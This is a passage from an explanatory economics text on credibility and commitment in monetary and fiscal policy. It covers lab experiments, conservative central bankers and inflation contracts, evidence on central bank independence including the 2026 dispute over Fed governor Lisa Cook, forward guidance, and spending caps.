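In a repeated version from 2001, the same pair played together, with a 5/6 chance of another round after each one. Total earnings fell between the levels under commitment and discretion, and were higher when planting was more profitable. The theory of reputation can explain this pattern. A dictator who takes the whole harvest gets $1 once. One who keeps to a tax rate t gets t dollars a round for six rounds on average, so keeping to it is worthwhile only if t is at least 1/6. If the initial beans are worth 50 cents, the peasant will accept any rate up to 50 per cent, so many rates satisfy both players. If the beans are worth 80 cents, the rate must be between about 17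 and 20 per cent, and if they are worth more than 83 cents, no rate satisfies both players.

### When policymakers did earn trust

In *Laboratory Experiments with an Expectational Phillips Curve*, Arifovic and Sargent (2003) used undergraduates to test McCallum's suggestion that a central bank can just stop trying to create surprises. One policymaker faced three to five forecasters in an economy where the natural rate of unemployment was 5 per cent. The inflation rate under discretion was also 5 per cent, and the best rate under commitment was zero.

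In nine of the 12 sessions, inflation started near 5 per cent and the policymaker gradually brought it close to zero, with forecasts following it down. In four of these sessions, inflation later climbed back towards 5 per cent for a time, but the results were still far better than those of Duffy and Heinemann.

Duffy and Heinemann think the timing of moves may explain the difference. Their policymakers saw the forecasts before choosing, so they knew exactly what they would gain from a surprise. Arifovic and Sargent's policymakers learned the forecasts only after setting inflation, so they could not be sure of surprising anyone.

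In theory, though, the one-shot equilibrium is the same under both timings. Once people had come to expect zero inflation, a policymaker in the earlier experiment could have guessed this without seeing their forecasts. Raising inflation to 2.5 per cent would then have halved that round's loss. If timing made the difference, it was probably because policymakers find it harder to resist a temptation when the reward is certain and visible.

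The two experiments also differed in what the forecasters knew and how long play could last. Arifovic and Sargent's forecasters didn't know how the economy worked or what the policymaker wanted, so they had to rely on past inflation and unemployment. This let a policymaker lead them gradually towards lower inflation. After each round there was a 98 per cent chance of another, up to a limit of 100 rounds, so the policymaker had far more time to benefit from the forecasters' trust than in the other experiment.

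A calculation with the scores from the water game shows how much the horizon can matter. Suppose people expect inflation of 80 and each round their forecasts move halfway towards the latest inflation rate. A policymaker who delivers 40 from now on scores 4,800 points less in the first round than one who continues with 80. With a 5/6 chance of another round, the later gains exceed the early losses by only about 70 points on average. With a 98 per cent chance, they exceed them by tens of thousands of points. Only an experiment that changed the timing alone could show how much of the difference it explains.

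### Weaker responses than theory predicts

Galiani and colleagues studied partial commitment with 160 students in Argentina. A citizen chose how hard to work, and a ruler could tax what the citizen produced. The ruler first promised a tax, and after the citizen had worked, chance decided whether the promise was binding. If it wasn't, the ruler could take everything. The ruler could also give up the power to tax in return for a payment that the citizen had promised. In one treatment, the citizen's promise was always binding and the ruler's never was.

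| Whose promise was binding | Predicted total payoff | Actual total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 1.00 | 1.51 |
| Ruler's, one time in four | 1.88 | 1.53 |
| Ruler's, three times in four | 2.50 | 1.96 |
| Citizen's, always | 2.50 | 2.01 |

In theory, raising the chance that the ruler's promise was binding from zero to one in four should have almost doubled the total payoff, but it had hardly any effect. Raising the chance to three in four increased the payoff considerably, though less than predicted. At three in four, rulers promised an average tax of about 1.42, lower than the predicted 1.83. At that average tax, a citizen's expected payoff was about 0.81 from working as hard as possible and 0.50 from not working at all, yet average effort was only 62 per cent of the maximum. Some citizens may have disliked the one-in-four risk of losing everything they produced.

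When the citizen's promise was binding, every ruler should have given up power in exchange for payment, but rulers did so in only 51 per cent of decisions. When nobody could commit, rulers gave up power in 10 per cent of cases, although a selfish citizen would have paid them nothing. These rulers received something on average, but less than rulers who kept their power.

Galiani and colleagues also describe an experiment by Bracht and Feltovich (2008) in which one player could deposit money before another decided whether to invest. The first player lost the deposit if they kept all the proceeds of the investment. Investment and sharing became the usual outcome only when the deposit was large.

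People who can commit don't always use that power as aggressively as they would in theory. In an experiment reported in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025), a proposer suggested how to split 12 euros and a responder could accept or refuse. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder nothing. In one treatment, the responder could first bind themselves to refuse anything below a certain amount. A selfish responder should have demanded 10 euros, because that would leave the proposer with 2 euros, the same as without an agreement. Most responders demanded about half the money.

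Fear of refusal can't fully explain this, because proposers in the ordinary game, without commitments, had the same incentives and claimed more for themselves. When both players could commit at the same time, proposers also bound themselves to roughly equal splits, although commitment could not improve their position. By the late rounds, almost every pair in the games with commitment reached a deal, while pairs in the ordinary game still often failed to agree. Chlaß and Miettinen think the behaviour fits best with reciprocity and a concern that both sides have equal opportunities.

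If so, an authority that uses its commitment to take nearly all the gains may provoke more resistance than the theory of leadership predicts. But resentment may matter less when the authority is large and distant, since two students splitting 12 euros have a more personal relationship than a tax office and a taxpayer.

### From students to authorities

Duffy and Heinemann expect the comparisons between their treatments to carry over to real central banks better than the exact numbers. They also cite field evidence that some central banks publish inflation forecasts strategically to influence private forecasts, as the student policymakers used announcements. But the students wanted unemployment of 120 because the scoring formula rewarded it, so the experiment can't test Alan Blinder's claim that real central bankers don't aim below the natural rate. The experiment's neutral language also removed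 professional norms and public criticism, which might make a real official keep a promise that a student would break.

A student policymaker in the water game held the job for six rounds on average and passed nothing on to a successor. The student's position was more like that of a finance minister who expects to lose office soon than that of a central bank with a decades-long record. The game may therefore understate what a lasting institution can achieve through reputation. Arifovic and Sargent's results support this, although their forecasters knew much less about the policymaker than financial markets know about a central bank.

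Commitment was perfect in the water game because the policymaker had already moved the water when the forecasters guessed, so they didn't have to trust a law or contract that someone might change later. The gap between 45 and 75 in average inflation therefore measures the benefit of a commitment that nobody can undo. A law that parliament can repeal brings less of that benefit, and a weak safeguard may bring almost none if citizens respond as they did in Galiani and colleagues' experiment.

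## Delegation, contracts and laws that bind the authority

A government that wants people to expect low inflation next year cannot set inflation in advance, but it can hand the decision to somebody else. If that person has different goals from the government, or would lose something by letting inflation rise, people may believe that person's promises even if they wouldn't believe the same promises from the government.

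### Delegates who want something else

In the 1950s, Schelling described how delegation can make a threat credible. A motorist's threat to sue over a dented door is hard to believe, because the lawsuit would cost more than the door. The same threat is easier to believe from an insurance company, which has many later claims to settle and wants a reputation for going to court. Schelling also mentions extortionists who send sadists to collect their money. An extortionist may gain nothing by hurting a victim who has already refused to pay, but a sadist would do it anyway.

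The economist John Vickers applied the idea to competing firms in 1985, and it works in Stackelberg's market. Suppose both firms choose their outputs at the same time, but one owner has hired a manager whose contract rewards profit plus 1/4 per unit sold. The manager maximises x(1 − x − y) + x/4, and the only equilibrium is x = 1/2 and y = 1/4. The firm earns the leader's profit of 1/8 although neither firm moved first, and the owner can recover the bonus by paying a lower salary. The rival must know about the contract and expect it to last, even though the owner would like to cancel it and produce 3/8 once the rival has settled on 1/4.

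### A central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does

Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, argued that society can gain by appointing a central banker who gives inflation "too large" a weight relative to employment. The cost of doing so appears only when the economy suffers shocks. Let s be a shock that raises unemployment after firms and workers have settled wages but before the bank chooses inflation:

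u = u_n − c(π − π_e) + s.

The shock averages zero. Under discretion, the bank still raises inflation until b(π − π*) = c(u − u*), which now gives

π = π* + (c/b)(u_n − u*) + [c/(b + c²)]s.

The middle term is the inflation bias from before, and the last term is the bank's response to the shock. With the earlier numbers (b = 1/2, c = 1 and a gap of 20 between u_n and u*), raising the banker's weight on inflation from 1/2 to 2 cuts the bias from 40 to 10. It also halves the response to shocks, from 2/3 to 1/3. If a shock of 30 arrives, a banker with society's weight lets inflation rise by 20 and unemployment by 10. The conservative banker lets inflation rise by only 10, so unemployment rises by 20.

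Society itself still gives inflation a weight of 1/2. If the shocks have a standard deviation of about 21, society's average losses are as follows.

| Who sets inflation | Average inflation | Response to shocks | Society's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banker with society's weight of 1/2 | 80 | 2/3 | 1,350 |
| Conservative banker with a weight of 2 | 50 | 1/3 | 675 |
| Banker who cares only about inflation | 40 | 0 | 850 |
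| Best binding rule | 40 | 2/3 | 550 |

With shocks of this size, 2 is the best weight the government can choose. If the standard deviation were about 57, the best weight would be 1.

Rogoff proves that the ideal weight on inflation is always above society's own but never infinite. A banker with society's weight already responds to shocks in the best way, so a slightly more conservative one responds almost as well and reduces the inflation bias enough to be worthwhile. If the banker's weight is already enormous, almost no bias remains, and choosing someone slightly less conservative improves the response to shocks while barely raising average inflation.

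Rogoff's *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems* (1986) describes the odd politics that the arrangement produces. Congress complains that the central banker keeps interest rates too high, and the complaint is sincere, because once wages are fixed Congress would prefer more inflation. It still reappoints the banker, because doing so lowers the inflation people expect next year. Matthew Canzoneri objected that the public can never be certain what a banker wants. Rogoff replies that people can still judge what a candidate probably wants from the candidate's career, friends and past statements.

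### A fine for inflation

Walsh (1995), in *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers*, showed that in principle a government can remove the bias without weakening the response to shocks. Suppose the banker shares society's preferences but loses t, in pay or in some other way, for every unit of inflation. The banker then minimises

b(π − π*)² + (u − u*)² + tπ.

A little more inflation now costs the banker 2b(π − π*) + t and still gains 2c(u − u*), so the banker stops where

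b(π − π*) = c(u − u*) − t/2.

People predict inflation correctly on average, so unemployment averages u_n. Average inflation therefore equals π* only if t/2 equals c(u_n − u*), and the right fine is

t = 2c(u_n − u*).

With the numbers above, the fine is 40 per unit of inflation. Substituting it into the banker's condition gives b(π − π*) = c(u − u_n), so the banker behaves as if content with the natural rate of unemployment. The fine for each extra unit of inflation is the same whatever the shock, so the response to shocks stays at 2/3. Society's average loss falls to 550, the same as under the best binding rule. To set the fine, the government has to know how far below the natural rate the banker would like unemployment to be, but not how much the banker dislikes inflation, because the weight b does not appear in the formula.

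A government that finds it awkward to fine its central banker can give the bank a lower inflation target instead. In *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, Lars Svensson sets the target equal to the socially best inflation rate minus the bias. Here the target is 0. The bias is still 40, so inflation averages 40, as society wanted. The two methods are identical because ½π² equals ½(π − 40)² + 40π minus a constant. The equivalence requires that unemployment not carry over from one year to the next and that the public accept a central bank that misses its official target every year.

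A fixed fine removes only a fixed bias. Herrendorf and Lockwood, in *Rogoff's "conservative" central banker restored*, consider wage-setters who already know something about the shock when they sign their contracts. If they know that unemployment will be 5 units higher than usual, the bank's temptation is also larger, and a fine of 40 leaves a bias of 10. With a banker whose weight is 2, the remaining bias would be only 2.5. A conservative banker can therefore help even with the contract in place, unless the government can adjust the contract to everything the wage-setters know.

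Real contracts of this kind are hard to find. Walsh (1995), in *Recent Central-Bank Reforms and the Role of Price Stability*, judged that New Zealand's system came closest but had not yet faced a real test. Under a 1989 law, the finance minister and the central bank's governor agreed on a range for inflation, originally 0 to 2 per cent, and a governor who missed it could lose the job. Inflation went above 2 per cent in 1995 and 1996, but the governor, Donald Brash, stayed in office, and a new agreement at the end of 1996 raised the ceiling to 3 per cent.

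### Who binds the government?

In *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995), Bennett McCallum argued that contracts between a government and its central bank do not overcome the motive for breaking promises but "merely relocate it." Suppose the government has announced a fine of 40 and people expect inflation of 40. Once wages are settled, the government would still prefer inflation of 53.3, and if it can quietly cancel the fine, the banker will deliver that. People who understand this will expect 80 from the start, as they would without the contract.

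The usual reply is that changing an institution costs more than breaking a promise. In the example, the government gains 267 by cancelling the fine, whatever inflation people expect, so a fixed cost of cancellation above 267 makes the contract fully credible. It also rules out a second equilibrium like the one that moderate penalties allowed in the duopoly, where the leader reneges because everyone expects it to.

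An institution can bind the government by being slow to change as well as by being hard to change. Torsten Persson and Guido Tabellini pointed out that it has to be hard to change only while existing wage contracts last, because by the next round of wage-setting people will have seen the change and adjusted their expectations. Rogoff makes a similar point about the United States, where a new law needs hearings and debates, so a charter that Congress could revoke next year still protects the central bank this year. He argues that somebody in the legislature will usually have a reason to stall, since surprise inflation helps debtors and hurts creditors. This is his answer to the opposite view, which he takes seriously, that the bank is a "mere veil" and that the government will overrule it as soon as they truly disagree.

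Jensen (1997), in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, was less hopeful, because he assumed that the government loses much less from a small change to the contract than from a large one. Suppose its loss is half the square of the change. A small cut in the fine then causes almost no loss, so the government always makes one. It does best by announcing a fine of 48 and cutting it to 36 once wages are settled. People foresee the cut and expect inflation of 44, so a tenth of the bias remains. Increasing the loss from changes reduces the remaining bias but never eliminates it.

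Jensen also found that such costs can undermine a government's reputation. If a broken promise brings one year of distrust, a government without a central banker will keep its promise if its discount factor is at least 1/3, as before. The contract reduces the gain from breaking the promise from 267 to 67. But it reduces the loss from distrust even more, from 800 to 80, because it holds inflation down even when nobody trusts the government. The government will therefore keep its promise only if its discount factor is at least 5/6.

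A government with a discount factor of 1/2 could sustain the ideal policy by reputation alone but not with the contract. But if trust failed for some other reason, the government would lose 1,200 a year without the contract and 480 with it. The students in the water game built little trust, so many governments might still prefer the contract.

In a reply also called *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, Rotondi (2000) adds that only the government has a reputation in Jensen's model. An independent banker who cares about the future can also build one by announcing an inflation target and meeting it whatever the government does. In that case, reappointment costs have to be fairly high, but not prohibitive.

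Other economists whom Rotondi discusses assume that the public can't observe monetary policy perfectly but can see the terms on which the government delegates it. The government would then have more to lose by tampering with those terms than with inflation. Maurice Obstfeld and Rogoff doubted that the terms are so visible, since a government could secretly compensate the banker for the fine.

A very high penalty for overruling the banker deters the government from doing so even after a disaster, when it would gain most. With a conservative banker whose weight is 2, the government gains 150 by overruling the banker in a normal year and 1,350 after a shock of 60. Susanne Lohmann proposed in 1992 that the penalty should lie between such figures, so that the banker is independent in normal years but can be overruled after a disaster.

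A constitutional amendment would be even harder to undo. Rogoff objects that its drafters can't foresee every kind of shock, that vague exceptions invite abuse, and that only the government might find it worthwhile to check compliance with very detailed exceptions. He also finds it plausible that even a constitution rests on reputation, because it survives only as long as people fear the consequences of the state revoking it.

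### Does independence lower inflation?

Governments widely adopted delegation. *The fallacies of central bank independence* (Forder, 2022) describes an extraordinarily rapid worldwide change in economic institutions that was practically complete by the time of the Bank of England Act 1998.

Much of the early evidence came from comparing countries. In 1993 Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers ranked the central banks of 16 rich countries by independence, using features such as who appointed the governor and whether the bank had to finance the government's deficit. From 1955 to 1988, inflation averaged about 3 per cent in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent banks, and about 8 per cent in Spain and New Zealand, which had the least. Countries with more independent banks did not have worse or more variable growth or unemployment.

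That last finding is hard to reconcile with Rogoff's model, in which a conservative central banker should make unemployment less stable. Perhaps the shocks were too small for this effect to show up in data from 16 countries, or perhaps independence works mainly by keeping politicians from causing shocks of their own.

In 1992, Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti examined central bank laws in 72 countries and found that legal independence was associated with lower inflation only in industrial countries. In developing countries, inflation was higher where central bank governors changed often. The law may have mattered less there than whether governments respected it, although governors can also lose their jobs because inflation is high.

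Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that the correlation came from the political influence of banks and other lenders, which lose from surprise inflation. Where they have influence, they both press for low inflation and defend the central bank that delivers it. When Posen added a measure of this influence to the comparison, independence no longer explained much. Similarly, a country whose public hates inflation, as many Germans did after the hyperinflation of the 1920s, might have had low inflation under any law. Posen also found that countries with independent central banks did not lose fewer jobs when they reduced inflation, although they should have if people believed those banks' promises more readily. Rotondi notes that Alesina disputed Posen's results.

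Comparisons over time have a similar weakness. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* reports that US inflation averaged 5.2 per cent from 1965 to 1989 and 2.0 per cent from 1990 until the article appeared, and that it fluctuated much less in the later period. But the Federal Reserve's legal independence hardly changed around 1990. Better judgement or stronger public demand for low inflation could have produced the fall without any new commitment.

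A sudden change in the law gives cleaner evidence about beliefs. In May 1997 the new British government unexpectedly let the Bank of England set interest rates. Within weeks, the gap between the yields on ordinary and inflation-linked government bonds, which reflects the inflation investors expect, fell by about half a percentage point. Britain's lenders and voters had not changed over that time, so Posen's argument can't easily explain the fall. But investors may have taken the decision partly as news about what the new government wanted.

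Politicians can also put pressure on a central bank without changing its legal status. Carola Binder used reports on individual countries and found that about one in ten central banks faced political pressure at any given time, and that this pressure was associated with higher and more persistent inflation. Politicians may also press harder when the economy is already in trouble, which could explain part of the association.

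Thomas Drechsel tried to deal with this problem in a 2024 study. He used archives to count personal contacts between US presidents and Federal Reserve officials from 1933 to 2016. Richard Nixon had 160, and Bill Clinton had six. A meeting need not involve pressure, so Drechsel used the well-documented case of 1971, when Nixon pushed the Fed's chairman, Arthur Burns, for easier money before an election, to identify which movements in the data reflected pressure. He estimates that six months of pressure half as strong as Nixon's raises the price level by about 7 per cent over the following decade and does not raise output. This is close to what the theory of the inflation bias predicts. The estimate depends heavily on one president, though, and oil and food prices also rose sharply in the years after 1971.

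Turkey is a more extreme case. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan dismissed three central bank governors between July 2019 and March 2021. The bank then cut its main interest rate from 19 to 14 per cent in the last four months of 2021 while inflation was rising. Annual inflation passed 85 per cent in October 2022.

### The dispute over the Federal Reserve

In the United States, President Donald Trump has repeatedly demanded lower interest rates, and in August 2025 he tried to fire Lisa Cook, one of the Fed's seven governors. He accused her of committing mortgage fraud before she joined the board, which she denies. According to the Associated Press' *What the Supreme Court's ruling in the Cook case means* (2026), removing her would let Trump name a more amenable official.

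On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that a president needs cause to dismiss a Fed governor, and it let Cook stay in office while lower courts hear the case. Sherman (2026) reports in *Supreme Court says Fed's Cook can keep her job for now* that on the same day the court overturned a 91-year-old precedent and let presidents dismiss the heads of other independent agencies at will. Congress can therefore still delegate interest rates to officials protected from dismissal, but it can no longer do so for matters such as competition policy and product safety.

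The limits of the remaining protection are unclear. The court did not decide whether the allegations against Cook amounted to cause, and it said in a footnote that Trump could try again after giving her proper notice and a chance to respond. PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026) reports that in October the White House set up a committee of three administration officials to investigate her. Cook's lawyer called it a façade for a decision already made, and on 17 November ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) reported that she would not attend the hearing. It was then set for 14 December, according to Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won't Attend 'Unfair Hearing' in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026).

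So far the law has provided the kind of delay that Rogoff had in mind. More than 15 months after the first attempt to remove her, Cook is still a governor, and many of the wage agreements in force at the time have expired. But delay protects the bank only from sudden changes. If a president can eventually replace governors by finding a cause, people who lend for ten or thirty years have reason to worry, even if people who sign one-year wage contracts don't.

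The president's own choice of chairman has not yet given him the cuts he wanted either. Kevin Warsh took over in 2026, and at his first meeting, in June, the Fed's policymakers voted 12–0 against a cut (Kuttner, 2026, *Kevin Warsh Decides Not to Be Trump's Toady*, an opinion column). Warsh then said that the bank would stay independent and bring inflation down (ABC News, 2026, *Federal Reserve Chair Warsh emphasizes political independence, signals focus on inflation*). In July, Trump told Halaschak (2026, *Trump says he will defer to Warsh on rate hike*) that he still wanted a cut but would leave the matter to Warsh. Inflation was well above the Fed's target, so everyone who voted may simply have thought that holding rates was the right policy. A year in which the economic case was close would be a harder test of the Fed's independence.

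### Promises about future interest rates

A central bank can also try to bind itself through forward guidance, an announcement about where interest rates will go. This matters most in a slump, when the bank has already cut its rate to about zero. If the bank promises to keep the rate there even after the economy has recovered, people expect more inflation and cheaper credit later, so they borrow and spend more now. When the recovery comes, the bank has already had this benefit and would rather raise the rate at once, and no law or contract makes it wait. Paul Krugman wrote in 1998 that a central bank in this position has to "credibly promise to be irresponsible," which is hard for a bank that has spent years building a reputation for controlling inflation.

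In 2012 Jeffrey Campbell, Charles Evans and two colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago distinguished two kinds of guidance that a central bank can give about its future policy. Odyssean guidance, named after Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast, is a promise to do something that the bank will not want to do when the time comes. Delphic guidance, named after the oracle at Delphi, is only a forecast of the economy and of how the bank will probably react.

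A central bank's statement can have opposite effects depending on whether people hear it as a promise or a forecast. "Rates will stay at zero for two years" is good news as a promise, because it means cheap credit during the recovery, but bad news as a forecast, because it means that the bank expects two bad years. *Reputation for Confidence* (Gáti and Handlan, 2025) quotes Loretta Mester, then president of the Cleveland Fed, who told colleagues in 2019 that most people would hear only the bad news and might spend less. Campbell and colleagues found signs in earlier data that private forecasters treated the Fed's statements as forecasts. When the statements pointed to unexpectedly high rates, the forecasters tended to predict lower unemployment, as if they had learned that the economy was strong.

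Reputation can support an Odyssean promise up to a point. *Credible Forward Guidance* applies a test like the one Chari and Kehoe used for taxes. It assumes that a central bank loses its credibility for some time if it raises rates too early. Even when the best promise is too long to be believable, the bank can credibly promise a shorter period at the lower bound, which still makes the recession considerably milder.

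In practice, central banks usually try to guide people without committing to a particular policy. Gáti and Handlan studied the alternative statements that Fed staff drafted before each meeting from 2005 to 2018, which numbered between two and nine per meeting, most often three. In their model, a bank that does not want to mislead the public still writes vaguely, because the public misjudges how sure the bank is of its forecasts and would give an exact figure too much or too little weight. The drafts support part of this account. The Fed's language was more precise when its officials sounded more certain, but it responded less than the model predicts to how certain the public thought they were.

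Guidance since the financial crisis has provided few clean tests of commitment. In August 2011 the Fed said that it expected to keep its rate near zero at least until the middle of 2013, and the yield on ten-year government bonds fell by about 0.2 percentage points that day. The Fed kept the rate there until December 2015. But unemployment was high and inflation low for most of that time, so the Fed probably never had to keep the rate low against its own wishes. The fall in yields doesn't show that investors took the statement as a promise, since a gloomy forecast would also have lowered them.

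Other guidance proved Delphic, and often wrong. In August 2013 the Bank of England said that it would not consider raising its rate until unemployment had fallen to 7 per cent, which it expected to take about three years. Unemployment had nearly fallen that far within months, and in February 2014 the Bank replaced the guidance with a vaguer version. The Reserve Bank of Australia said repeatedly in 2021 that it did not expect to raise its rate until 2024 at the earliest, then raised it in May 2022. It had attached conditions about inflation and wages, but many people understood the statements as a promise and relied on them when taking out mortgages. The governor, Philip Lowe, later apologised to them.

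A central bank can also do harm by keeping a promise. In September 2020 the Fed promised not to raise its rate until the labour market had fully recovered and inflation had reached 2 per cent and was on course to exceed it for a while. It did not raise the rate until March 2022, when consumer prices were almost 8 per cent higher than a year earlier. Economists disagree about how much of the delay came from the promise and how much from the Fed's belief that the inflation would soon pass.

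The Fed's first statement under Warsh, in June 2026, dropped forward guidance altogether. Daly (2026), in *Fed Scraps Forward Guidance Under Chair Kevin Warsh*, expects the preference for surprise to make markets more volatile for companies. The Fed also began reviewing how it makes and explains decisions, according to The Straits Times' *Warsh kicks off new Fed era with sweeping review* (2026). While rates are above zero, the Fed can influence spending by changing them, so it has no urgent need to make promises about future rates. If the next slump takes rates back to zero, it will have to decide whether to ask people to believe such promises again.

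## How much discretion a rule should leave

The Federal Reserve's promise of September 2020 showed how harmful a commitment can become when the economy changes after the authority makes it. A rule that listed every possible event and the right response to each would avoid this problem. Real rules are much shorter, because nobody can foresee every event and outsiders often can't check whether an event has happened. Haubrich and Ritter (1996), in *Dynamic Commitment and Imperfect Policy Rules*, point out that the law that created the Federal Reserve contains nothing about oil crises.

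### The price of a fixed rate

The scoring formula from the water game shows when a rigid rule is worth having. Suppose the bank faces shocks like those in Rogoff's model, with variance V. The best binding rule offsets two-thirds of each shock, so shocks lower the score by an average of 2V/3 points a year. If the bank must deliver exactly 40 every year, unemployment absorbs the whole shock and the average loss is 2V. The rigid rule therefore loses 4V/3 more points a year than the best rule.

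Discretion deals with shocks as well as the ideal rule does, but it adds an inflation bias of 40, which loses 1,600 points. The rigid rule is therefore better unless the shock variance V is above 1,200, a standard deviation of about 35 units of unemployment. In the laboratory game the standard deviation was only about 11.5, so the rigid rule would have lost about 178 points a round.

The same threshold applies to single years. If people's expectations fit whichever system is in force, discretion gives a better result than the fixed rate in any year when the shock exceeds about 35 units in either direction. A government that was right to choose the fixed rate can therefore still regret it after a large shock.

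### Why a cap on inflation can be the best rule

If everyone can see the shocks, the government can write the right responses into the rule. *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy* (Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe, 2003) studies the harder case in which only the monetary authority knows the state of the economy. A rule that allowed more inflation whenever the authority reported a need for it would fail, because the authority would be tempted to report that need every year.

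In the main example, unemployment u is U + x − π, where x is expected inflation and π is actual inflation. Society loses half the sum of u² and (π − θ)², where θ is the inflation rate that would do the least direct harm that year. Only the authority sees θ, which averages zero. The ideal policy sets inflation at θ/2. An authority with discretion chooses U + θ/2, which responds correctly to θ but is too high by U, so U measures the temptation to inflate.

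The best rule caps inflation and lets the authority choose any rate up to the cap. If θ is equally likely to be anywhere between −4 and 4 percentage points, their model gives the following caps.

| Temptation (U) | Best cap | Share of years in which the cap binds | Average inflation with the cap | Average inflation under discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.625 | 1.5 | 25% | 0.375 | 0.625 |
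| 1.5 | 1 | 50% | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2.625 | 0.5 | 75% | 0.375 | 2.625 |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 4 |

When U is 1.5, the cap removes about half of the loss that discretion causes relative to the ideal policy. Fixing inflation at zero would be slightly worse than discretion, because it would make no use of what the authority knows. Once U reaches 4, the temptation is so strong that the best rule leaves no discretion. These results depend on the size of U relative to the range of θ, so if θ varied twice as much, U would have to reach 8 before the best rule left no discretion.

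The rule needs no lower limit on inflation because the authority is never tempted to choose too little. A lower limit would stop it from choosing low inflation when that was justified, and people would expect more inflation as a result.

A more elaborate rule might let the authority exceed the cap this year in return for some punishment later. In an employment contract, a worker's fine goes to the employer, so the punishment wastes nothing. The monetary authority in this model wants what society wants, so the only way to punish it is to make everybody worse off in later years. Athey and colleagues prove that such punishments do more harm than good. They take any rule that uses these punishments and replace some range of permitted inflation rates with the average of that range. Expected inflation stays the same. The authority can respond less precisely to its information, but less punishment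 is needed to keep its reports honest, and society gains on balance.

The proof requires that a higher θ always make the authority want extra inflation more. It also restricts the distribution of θ. If θ is at or above a given level, the chance that it lies right at that level must rise steadily with the level, and a matching condition must hold from the other end. The even spread in the example satisfies both conditions. Athey and colleagues also construct cases in which the restriction fails at a single point and the best rule uses later punishments. Christopher Sleet found in 2001 that punishments can also help if the public later gets fairly accurate evidence of what the authority knew. If the public can see part of the relevant information in advance, such as the price of oil, the cap can move with it.

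### Limits on government spending

Governments also face rules that cap their spending, deficits or debt. The usual theory of these rules comes from a model of personal saving. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) studies people who know they will be tempted to spend too much but can't predict how much they will need. Under a condition on how likely different needs are, the best protection is a minimum level of saving with complete freedom above it.

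The same mathematics applies to a government that values public spending more than its citizens do. Citizens give public spending a weight of θ, which depends on current needs that only the government can see. The government gives it a weight of θ/β, where β is less than 1. The problem here comes from the government's bias, and people's expectations play no part in it, but the remedy is again a cap, this time on spending.

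Suppose θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5, and β is 0.8, so the government overvalues spending by a quarter. The best cap is the amount the government would choose when θ is 1, so it binds in the half of cases where θ is above 1. Citizens would choose that same amount if θ were 1.25, the average need in those cases. The cap is therefore right on average when it binds, though it is too loose for the lower needs and too tight for the higher ones.

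Citizens gain nothing from government discretion when θ is above 1.2, because the government then wants to spend more than they would want even in the worst possible emergency. A more biased government needs a tighter cap. With β at 2/3 the cap binds in three-quarters of cases, and with β at 1/2 or below it always binds, so the rule fixes spending completely.

If the condition on needs fails, a plain cap is no longer best. A rule may do better by forbidding some middle range of spending, or by making the government waste money if it chooses certain amounts, which discourages it from exaggerating its needs. Ambrus and Egorov's *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"* makes two corrections to the original results, which show that such waste can be worthwhile in more cases than Amador and colleagues had thought.

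Needs also tend to persist from one year to the next, so future rules can help deter a government from exaggerating them. *Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Persistent Shocks* (Halac and Yared, 2014) studies a government that is tempted to claim high needs when its needs are low. The best rule set at the outset responds to high spending this year by making the limits too loose next year. If this year's needs really are low, next year's probably will be too, and loose limits will then lead to wasteful borrowing. Loose future limits are therefore worse for a government that exaggerates its needs than for one whose needs really are high.

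This plan is itself time inconsistent, because when next year comes, the government would prefer sensible limits to the loose ones it planned. If each government sets the rule for its own period, just before learning its needs, the best rule it can choose is a debt limit based on its current debt and last year's needs. If the government instead keeps to the original plan, a long run of high needs can lead it to borrow as much as it can.

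### When the penalties are weak

A spending cap works as described only if the government obeys it. Halac and Yared (2022), in *Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Limited Enforcement*, assume that the government can borrow as much as it likes and that society can only penalise it afterwards. The penalties have a maximum size and hurt society as well as the government.

The best rule is still a deficit limit, but a looser one than society would choose if it could enforce the rule perfectly. Any breach brings the largest possible penalty, and borrowing within the limit brings none. Moderate penalties for moderate breaches would do society some harm each time they were imposed, while giving the government less reason to stay within the limit.

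Society can set the limit so loosely that the government always prefers to comply. Or it can set a tighter limit that restrains the government in most years, and accept that the government will break it and take the penalty when needs are extreme. The tighter limit is better only if penalties are weak and extreme needs are rare. A breach therefore doesn't always mean that a rule has failed. If society can make the penalties harsher, it should also tighten the limit, and breaches will become less common.

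When no outsider can impose a penalty, the punishment must be one that later governments will carry out willingly. Halac and Yared (2017), in *Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Self-Enforcement*, find that this punishment is a period of overspending that ends when a government meets a specified condition.

### Escape clauses

Some rules explicitly allow the authority to set them aside in an emergency. Flood and Isard (1989), in *Monetary Policy Strategies*, favour combining a simple rule that outsiders can check with discretion for shocks so unusual that nobody has yet worked out the right response. But if the authority decides what counts as an emergency, it needs a reason not to declare one every year. A fixed penalty for leaving the rule, such as lost votes, can provide that reason, because the authority will then leave the rule only when the gain is large.

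Susanne Lohmann proposed letting the government overrule a conservative central banker. In Lohmann's model, the government never has to use this power, because after a large shock the banker gives way just enough that the government would lose more than it gained by overruling.

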